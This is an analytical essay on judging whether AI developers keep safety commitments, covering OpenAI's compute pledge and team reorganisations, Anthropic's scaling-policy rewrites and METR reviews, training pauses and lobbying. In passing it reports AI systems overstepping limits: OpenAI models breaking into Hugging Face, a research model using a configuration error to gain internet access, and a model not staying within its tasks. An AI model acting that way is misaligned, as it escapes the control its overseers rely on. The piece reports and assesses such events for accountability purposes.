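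A study that Sharma led is a better test of Anthropic. He and his colleagues automatically analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Users tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others, which is commercially awkward because it suggests that a developer could lose users' approval by protecting them. Anthropic published the study in January 2026, less than two weeks before he resigned.

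## Whether budgets, teams and promises last

A company can pass all the tests described so far and fail some of them two years later. Safety programmes are easiest to fund when money is plentiful and the public is watching. They are harder to defend when competitors release products faster or investors want a profit, so an assessor should check the company's promises again after it has faced these pressures.

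Checking whether a company kept a promise requires the original wording, because people often remember a simpler or stronger promise than the company made. The assessor notes any amount, date or threshold in the promise, finds out when the promise became expensive to keep, and checks what the company did then. For example, Philip Morris International pledged $960 million over twelve years to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and paid less than half of it. Anyone can compare the pledge with the payments because it specified an amount and a length.

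A company breaks a promise if it misses a deadline it set for itself. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety policy and promised to revise it within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that xAI had missed the deadline. The company published the finished policy in August.

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. From 2018 Google's AI principles listed uses that it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that broke international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025, which did not break the promise but meant that nobody could rely on it any more. Two Google executives cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win.

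Rewriting a rule is sometimes sensible, since a company may discover that the old one measured the wrong thing. A change is more suspicious if it comes shortly before the old rule would have required a sacrifice, if the new version prohibits nothing, or if the company makes it without telling anyone.

Other promises are too vague to break. In 2023, for example, AI companies promised the White House that they would empower trust and safety teams "generally". An assessor who only counts broken promises will favour companies that made vague ones, so a company deserves some credit for making a promise specific enough to break.

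### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. The company promised the team a lot of computing power, or "compute", which AI researchers need for almost every experiment.

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of its compute pledge. In one, OpenAI was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the other, it would use the 20 per cent over four years to work on aligning superintelligent AI. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

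The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of everything it would have by 2027. The South China Morning Post reported that the company was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute it had secured "over the next four years", which readers could easily mistake for the larger amount.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and used 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. The pledge, a fifth of the compute already secured, would come to 20 units, or about 1.3 per cent of the 1,500 used over the four years. A fifth of the total would be 300 units.

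The team did not get even the smaller amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said its share of the company's quarterly compute budget never came close to the pledge, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. One said nobody had told the team how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent in each of the four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the final year.

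Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his influence. Another source thought the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team's compute depended more on Sutskever's standing than on the pledge.

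After both leaders left, OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. This is a reasonable approach to research, but it does not explain why managers refused the team's requests while the pledge was still in effect.

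OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet the pledge, and could count alignment work by any of its teams towards it. The company has so much more compute now that it may already have used the promised amount. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has published neither the amount it had secured by July 2023 nor how much it has used for alignment since. OpenAI may still keep its promise to work on the problem, but Kahn's evidence suggests that within a year it had failed the team it advertised.

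OpenAI did keep a smaller promise from the same period. When it set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it said it would publish an update on the recommendations it adopted after a 90-day review (Fortune, 2024), and it did so that September. This is weaker evidence of commitment, because a public update costs much less than a fifth of a company's compute.

### Safety moves into research

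OpenAI has closed other safety teams since then. In October 2024 it dissolved the group that advised it on readiness for very advanced AI. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had described as working to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). OpenAI gave the members other roles and made their leader its chief futurist.

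The safety teams also moved further from the chief executive. Altman used to oversee them directly, but he handed them to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, to concentrate on raising money and building data centres. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* summarises The Information's report of this change. In July 2026 Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety.

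Maxwell Zeff of Wired, who saw the memo, reported that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would be his interim replacement. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, wrote that OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

Chen said OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This could well help, since a team that sees a model only at the end can do little except object. But Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, so she may have to settle conflicts between them that two executives would once have argued in front of their boss. Faster releases will probably produce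 more of these conflicts.

Zico Kolter testified at the Musk trial that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI in May 2026, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He listed teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, and the document that sets out how models should behave, as well as teams that investigate problems. He also said other teams were doing some of the research that the Superalignment and readiness teams had once done.

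Two hundred people is eight times the size of the Superalignment team when it closed, but Kolter was counting everyone who did any kind of safety work, including kinds that also help sales. A single figure can't show whether the safety staff has grown or shrunk, or whether it has kept up with the rest of the company. An assessor would need the same count every year, along with the total number of employees and the compute that safety staff used.

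### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe, and designed ways to contain the danger. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of its models' attack on Hugging Face. It said senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI called the changes "streamlining" ahead of its planned sale of shares to the public. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman defending them as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

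OpenAI disputed the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (Engadget, 2026) corrects an earlier version that had repeated the newspaper's claim. Engadget apologised for the error and understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

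The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin, who acknowledged she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing her own article, noted that the two accounts agree on how the company divides the work. Different senior people are responsible for different dangers. The work continues, and nobody seems to have lost a job over it.

Whether these people still form a team depends partly on how "team" is defined. It matters more whether anyone below the head of safety works full-time on assessing all the dangers together. A model that is only moderately good at hacking and at working unsupervised might be dangerous because it can do both, yet a specialist in each area could pass it. Constantin's original article claimed that no single team had an overall view of the dangers any more. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain has one, but she also has to run the rest of the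 safety organisation.

The reorganisation did not single out safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left around the same time, and quoted a source who saw the departures as an overdue removal of poor leaders. It also cited a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. A badly timed reorganisation can weaken a company's safety work even when safety is not its target.

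Before-and-after figures would help to establish whether the new arrangement is better or worse than the old one:

| What to compare | Sign that safety work is stronger | Sign that it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff and compute for testing catastrophic risks | They grow at least as fast as the number of models to test | They stay flat while releases speed up |
| When safety staff first test a model | During training, when developers can still change it cheaply | In the last days before launch |
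| Who signs the overall judgement of risk | One named person whose pay does not depend on launch dates | Several specialists, none of them responsible for combined risks |
| What happens after a bad result | Developers retrain, restrict or delay the model | Managers reinterpret the result or change the threshold |

OpenAI hasn't published these figures. The trouble started before Chen's memo, so the attack on Hugging Face isn't evidence against the new structure, and it might even be a good reason to replace the old one. Outsiders also don't know whether the staff doing preparedness work had any part in the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

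### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the policy's versions by the research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

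Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the company more discretion. One allowed it to deploy or store a model if the model was far enough from the next threshold or the required safeguards were already in place. If Anthropic couldn't introduce those safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It did not have to stop, and it would decide for itself what level of risk was acceptable.

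In May 2025 Anthropic also reduced the range of insiders that its next level of security had to protect against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need that level. The change concerned a fairly narrow threat, but an assessor should look for changes timed like this one.

The biggest revision was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The row on pausing relies partly on Time magazine's account of the new policy.

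| | First version (September 2023) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | Anthropic delays development if it thinks that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| Rules for the whole industry | Mixed with Anthropic's own commitments | A separate list of recommendations |
| What Anthropic must publish | Mainly the policy and its assessments of models | Also a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports with a procedure for outside review |

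Anthropic said it had learned a lot in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It had found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Voss (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time a blunter reason, competitive pressure.

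The argument from competition is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will soon build the most powerful models. This is a serious argument, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to pause matters most when competitors continue, so if it lapses for that reason, it never offered much protection.

Chris Painter of METR told Time he had a different worry, that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever triggering a warning. Anthropic could answer that ambiguous thresholds don't give reliable warnings either.

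Anthropic therefore rewrote its promise rather than breaking it. To its credit, it keeps the old versions of the policy on its website with the changes marked, so anyone can see what it has removed. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the fifth version in less than five months. Outsiders can hardly hold a company to a rule that may change before they have checked it.

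Some of the new commitments are easier to check than the old ones. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as many weaknesses as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

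A precise goal with a date and a real chance of failure is much better evidence than a promise to take safety seriously. It would be better still if someone else had made the comparison. The goal also demands much less than the promise alongside it in the policy's history, since Anthropic could meet the goal without delaying any product.

The risk reports have also revealed failures, which show that a safeguard can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the second report, highlights an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result.

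Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises AI developers, had been sceptical about Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credits the company with disclosing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He adds that he is assuming it hasn't left out the worst.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk that AI will take over AI research and speed it up dangerously. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published an updated review that took those plans into account.

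The second review concerned a numerical threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause, rather than, say, faster growth in compute.

In its public report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the speed-up had already exceeded two. METR calculated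 a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

All these statements can be true together, but no one can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's own later estimate was also about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have thought Anthropic was some way from its threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

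In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold.

The public knows about the difference between the two versions because Anthropic gave METR the private one and let it publish its criticism. Few companies in any industry have done this, and a company that only wanted a good reputation would have had little reason to. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That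 is a good reason on both safety and commercial grounds, so the redactions show very little about Anthropic's motives. Because of the redactions, readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

Anthropic changed its position quickly. Early in November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

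The previous day, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 saying it did not consider that the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The episode supports Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are ambiguous, since even one that included a number allowed three different answers within about a week.

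A threshold is only useful if something happens when a company crosses it. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Dario Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that lists voluntary steps the company has taken towards the laws he would like to see. The pause is too recent to count as a promise that has lasted. An assessor should look again after a competitor has released a better model than Anthropic's best public one.

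### Teams at Microsoft, Meta and Google

Much less is public about budgets and promises at other developers, and the best-known cases are older. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people doing such work across its product teams. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI products, where Meta said they would continue to work on preventing harm.

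These explanations closely resemble the one OpenAI gave in 2026. They may all be true, since specialists who sit with engineers often learn about problems sooner. But a company would also give this explanation if it wanted fewer people raising objections. None of the three companies published figures that would distinguish between these reasons, such as how many of the reassigned staff still spent most of their time on safety a year later.

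Google was late in keeping a promise to the White House to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all new significant models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the model had been an experimental release. The delay was short, but people were already using the model. If a company can exempt any release by calling it experimental, it can decide for itself when its promise applies.

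These cases don't support a ranking of companies. Press coverage is uneven, and most companies made no measurable pledge about compute, so they can't be reported to have broken one, as OpenAI was with its Superalignment team.

### Scorecards

Several groups have tried to compare companies more systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored the 16 companies that signed the eight White House commitments in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses or ran a programme to detect insider threats. For each question, they searched what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and gave one point for sufficient evidence and zero if they found none.

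The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 questions, and Apple lowest with 13 per cent, or four questions. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all scored at least 60 per cent. xAI was not a signatory. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero.

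A company that acted on a commitment could still score zero in this study if the researchers found no sufficient published evidence of it. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. They also have good reason not to publish how they protect their model weights, because the details could help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop models at all, so the commitment never suited them.

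The researchers used only what companies had published because this was fairer, as each company could improve its score by publishing more. But this also meant that press reports could not lower a score. Kahn's article on the missing compute appeared seven months before the study's cut-off date, but it could not count against OpenAI, which ranked first.

The choice of questions favours paperwork too. Seven of the 30 questions are about public reporting and only three are about the security of model weights. If each question counts equally, a company that reports thoroughly but guards its weights badly will score higher than one that does the opposite. A company can also raise its score merely by employing more people to write documents.

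Suppose one company keeps nine of its ten promises but documents only five of them, while another keeps six and documents all six. The second will score higher, although the first has done more. If such scores affect a company's reputation, its managers will sensibly put more effort into documentation.

The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies publish a progress report, for instance after six months. They also want to know whether the commitments changed what companies did. The scores can't show this, because a company gets the same point for a practice it would have adopted anyway.

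For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collects public information, sends companies a questionnaire and asks a panel of independent experts to grade them. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received a D or D−, and the index did not cover Microsoft. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI that humans can't control.

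Expert graders can recognise a policy that is well written but weak, which they couldn't do with yes-or-no questions alone. But their grades depend on what they think a good policy should contain, and the institute has strong views on how dangerous AI is. The companies decide what to put in the questionnaire. The grades are also a year old and predate Anthropic's new policy, OpenAI's merger of safety into research and the attack on Hugging Face.

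Neither method would have caught the problem with Anthropic's August report. Graders who saw only the public version would have given the company credit for publishing 186 pages, and would not have known that the company was less certain in private. METR found out because it could read both versions.

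## What the company gives up and what it lobbies for

Writing a policy or filling in a questionnaire takes an AI developer very little time or money, so careful and careless companies can both do it. A costly signal is an action that shows commitment because an insincere company would not find it worthwhile. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers can recognise able workers before hiring them. Able workers need less effort to get a degree. If the extra pay graduates receive justifies that effort, but not the greater effort less able workers would need, only able workers will get one. Employers can then use the degree to identify able workers, even if the course taught nothing useful for the job.

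### When a sacrifice is informative

The same reasoning works for ethics and safety programmes. Suppose a programme brings a company a reputational benefit B, in the form of customers, recruits and friendlier regulators. Its net cost is s to a sincere company and w to an insincere one. Each company runs the programme if the benefit is greater than its own net cost, so the programme separates them only if

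s < B < w.

The sincere company's net cost is lower because it values the results themselves. Suppose the programme costs either company 16 in salaries, computing and delayed sales. The sincere company thinks preventing harm is worth 10, so its net cost is 6. The insincere company values the same results at only 2, because they reduce lawsuits, so its net cost is 14.

| Reputational benefit (B) | Sincere company's gain (B − 6) | Insincere company's gain (B − 14) | Who runs the programme |
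|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | −10 | Neither |
| 10 | 4 | −4 | Only the sincere company |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | Both |

When the benefit is 10, an outsider who sees the programme can conclude that the company is sincere. If a scandal then makes the public more worried and the benefit rises to 20, both companies pay for the programme, so an assessor who started with even odds that a company was sincere should keep them. When the benefit is 4, neither company runs the programme, so an outsider can't infer anything from its absence.

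A sincere company can respond to public concern by doing more. If doubling the programme doubles its costs and results, the two companies' net costs become 12 and 28, and a benefit of 20 again falls between them and separates the companies. So as public attention grows, a sacrifice must be larger to count as evidence of sincerity.

High spending alone is weak evidence that a company is sincere. An advertising campaign about safety may cost a fortune, but neither a sincere company nor an ethics-washing one values the campaign for its own sake. The net cost is therefore the same for both (s equals w), so no benefit could make the campaign worthwhile for only the sincere company.

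The model also rests on the assumption that the companies differ only in how much they care about ethics. But a company also loses little by postponing a launch if it has no product ready, or by annoying the army if it has few military customers. For each sacrifice, an assessor has to check whether the company had little to lose for reasons unrelated to ethics.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

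Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, the day Anthropic's rewritten safety policy took effect, he met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was "a significant supply chain risk",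 and three days later his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

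On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think Congress had meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

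Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company suing over its losses has reason to give a high estimate, but the losses go beyond military sales. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

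How strongly Anthropic's refusal signals sincerity depends on the loss the company expected when it refused. The contract was small next to the $14 billion annual rate of revenue the company had reported earlier that month. But the press had already reported Hegseth's threat to blacklist the company, and a blacklisting could drive away much larger customers.

Commercial interest could also explain Anthropic's position in the dispute. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, and its engineers could easily find jobs elsewhere if it stopped being careful. It said it refused autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough, a reason any manufacturer worried about a faulty product might give. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days. Anthropic's annual rate of revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*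 (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Demand for AI was growing anyway, so this doesn't mean that the dispute helped.

On 26 February, Anthropic could hardly have counted on the downloads, but it faced a specific threat of blacklisting from someone able to carry it out. Its refusal is therefore strong evidence that it meant these two restrictions. The refusal is much weaker evidence about the company's other promises, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development in the same week.

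OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said that the contract, existing law and its own technical controls ruled out much the same uses. Sam Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI negotiated clearer wording on surveillance. If those limits hold, OpenAI gave up much less for similar protection, which would make it a better negotiator but not necessarily less sincere. Outsiders haven't seen the whole contract. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but that is ethics-washing only if it had told the public it would refuse such work.

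### OpenAI's paused training

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on the model until the safeguards were in place, and said this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed development because of cyber risks.

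Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

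OpenAI wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave one figure, for computing power. Automated systems that monitor models for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access use roughly 20 per cent as much as the models themselves use to run. If a system raises the most serious kind of alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the work.

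To OpenAI's credit, it applied the rule for critical models before it was sure that Astra was one, even though it was under pressure to speed up. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by 18 per cent between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that the company was falling behind Anthropic.

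But the pause came a few weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, and the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* mentions Bernie Sanders threatening Senate action. In Spence's terms, the attack reduced w. An insincere company would also have been reluctant to keep training models it could not contain, so the pause in August was closer to ordinary prudence and less impressive than it would have been in June.

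Online commentators quoted by Liu were more suspicious. Some called the pause marketing, and one wondered whether safety might become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a sincere pause from either of these. Altman said he still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so customers saw no immediate difference. A company can also use the idle computers for other work. Training schedules written before the attack would help an auditor work out what OpenAI lost.

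OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days (Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026)), but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. A company that paused mainly for publicity would probably have publicised it more. The second pause also shows that the first had not fixed the problem. Long-term spending on monitoring is probably better evidence of sincerity than either pause, provided it continues when nobody is asking about it.

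### Models held back from release

Several developers have finished a model and then delayed, restricted or cancelled its release. Each decision has both an ethical and a commercial explanation.

| Model | What the company did | Ethical explanation | Commercial explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA (2021–22) | Gave the public only limited access until after ChatGPT appeared | The chatbot could mislead or offend people | A mistake could damage Google's reputation and its search business |
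| Anthropic's first Claude (2022) | Had a model ready in the summer, but released Claude in March 2023 | A launch might have started a race | A small company may not have been ready to sell it |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos (2026) | Gave access to selected organisations in April and released a safer version in June | Defenders needed time to fix flaws that attackers could use it to find | Scarcity attracted attention and large customers |
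| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Delayed it in August and released it on 3 September | It might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks | Another break-in could bring lawsuits and stricter rules |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Decided not to release it | It did not stay within the scope of its tasks | Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions |

Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot in 2022 may be the best evidence in the table, because few people outside the field were paying attention and the company had little reputation to gain. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won customers Anthropic might have had. But the account comes from Anthropic, and nobody knows how popular its chatbot would have been.

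In December 2022 Google's leaders gave staff a commercial reason for being cautious about releasing a chatbot. They said mistakes would hurt Google more than a start-up because people trusted its search results. Two months later Google announced a rival to ChatGPT. Competition evidently outweighed the earlier caution, though this doesn't show that the caution was fake.

The Astra delay lasted 27 days from OpenAI's first announcement, and the company then released the model at the critical level. That may have been long enough to build the safeguards. The delay also brought OpenAI some goodwill from the government, which was working on a process for evaluating models before release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

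Companies give up almost nothing by withholding some models. OpenAI kept the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, from the public for nine months in 2019, and Meta declined to release its speech generator Voicebox in 2023 for fear of misuse, but neither was a product with customers waiting. A delay is better evidence of sincerity if a competitor is selling something similar and the delay continues after the news coverage ends, which is why Anthropic's pause of 30 November is still hard to judge.

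### Voluntary codes and binding rules

AI developers often say they can't give up more because a less careful competitor would take their customers. A company that means this should welcome a law that restrains everyone, since the law would remove the disadvantage. Its lobbying is therefore evidence of whether it is sincere about this excuse, as well as about its promises.

British tobacco companies spent decades under voluntary agreements with the government. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, the first, in 1972, included "health hints" on cigarette packs, such as advice to "leave a long stub". A 1989 industry planning document shows that the industry knew such agreements didn't work but promoted them because they kept out compulsory rules and gave companies access to governments and credibility with them.

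The companies also quietly evaded the agreements. Researchers found that children still saw a great deal of tobacco marketing after the industry had agreed to restrict it. Britain did not make health warnings compulsory until 1991, following a European directive that Margaret Thatcher's government had opposed, and the warnings covered only 6 per cent of the pack. The industry ran youth smoking prevention programmes, often with governments. Its internal documents show that the programmes' real purpose was to fight regulation, and studies found that they either had no effect or increased smoking.

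The article was written by three people who want governments to keep companies out of policymaking on their own products, so it is not neutral. A voluntary code can also be an honest stopgap while legislators decide what to do. The tobacco companies' codes fail the test because the companies knew the codes were ineffective and used them to prevent a law that might have worked.

Rodrigo Ochigame made a similar charge against technology companies in a 2019 article for The Intercept, *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*. Ochigame had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, which took part in projects with the companies, and had resigned that summer. The article distinguishes three possibilities:

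- no legal regulation, so that ethical principles remain voluntary;
- moderate regulation, requiring technical adjustments that hardly affect profits;
- restrictive regulation, which limits or bans a technology.

Ochigame argued that the technology industry tends to support voluntary principles and moderate regulation that doesn't much affect profits, but to oppose laws that restrict or ban a technology, and that talk of "ethical AI" helped it do so. The main example was facial recognition. San Francisco and several other cities banned official use of it in 2019, but Microsoft lobbied for a weaker law in Washington state that would have required tests of the software.

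This account is a former insider's interpretation, and many people who worked on AI ethics had no ties to the companies. Microsoft may have sincerely believed that testing was better than a ban. But the threefold distinction is useful, because a company that says it supports regulation may mean only regulation that doesn't interfere with its business.

### Where AI developers stood on actual rules

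Nearly every leading developer has said it favours some regulation. Their positions on particular proposals differ more.

| Proposal | Developers on the stricter side | Developers on the looser side |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), which required safety plans and made developers liable for some catastrophes; the governor vetoed it | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google and Meta |
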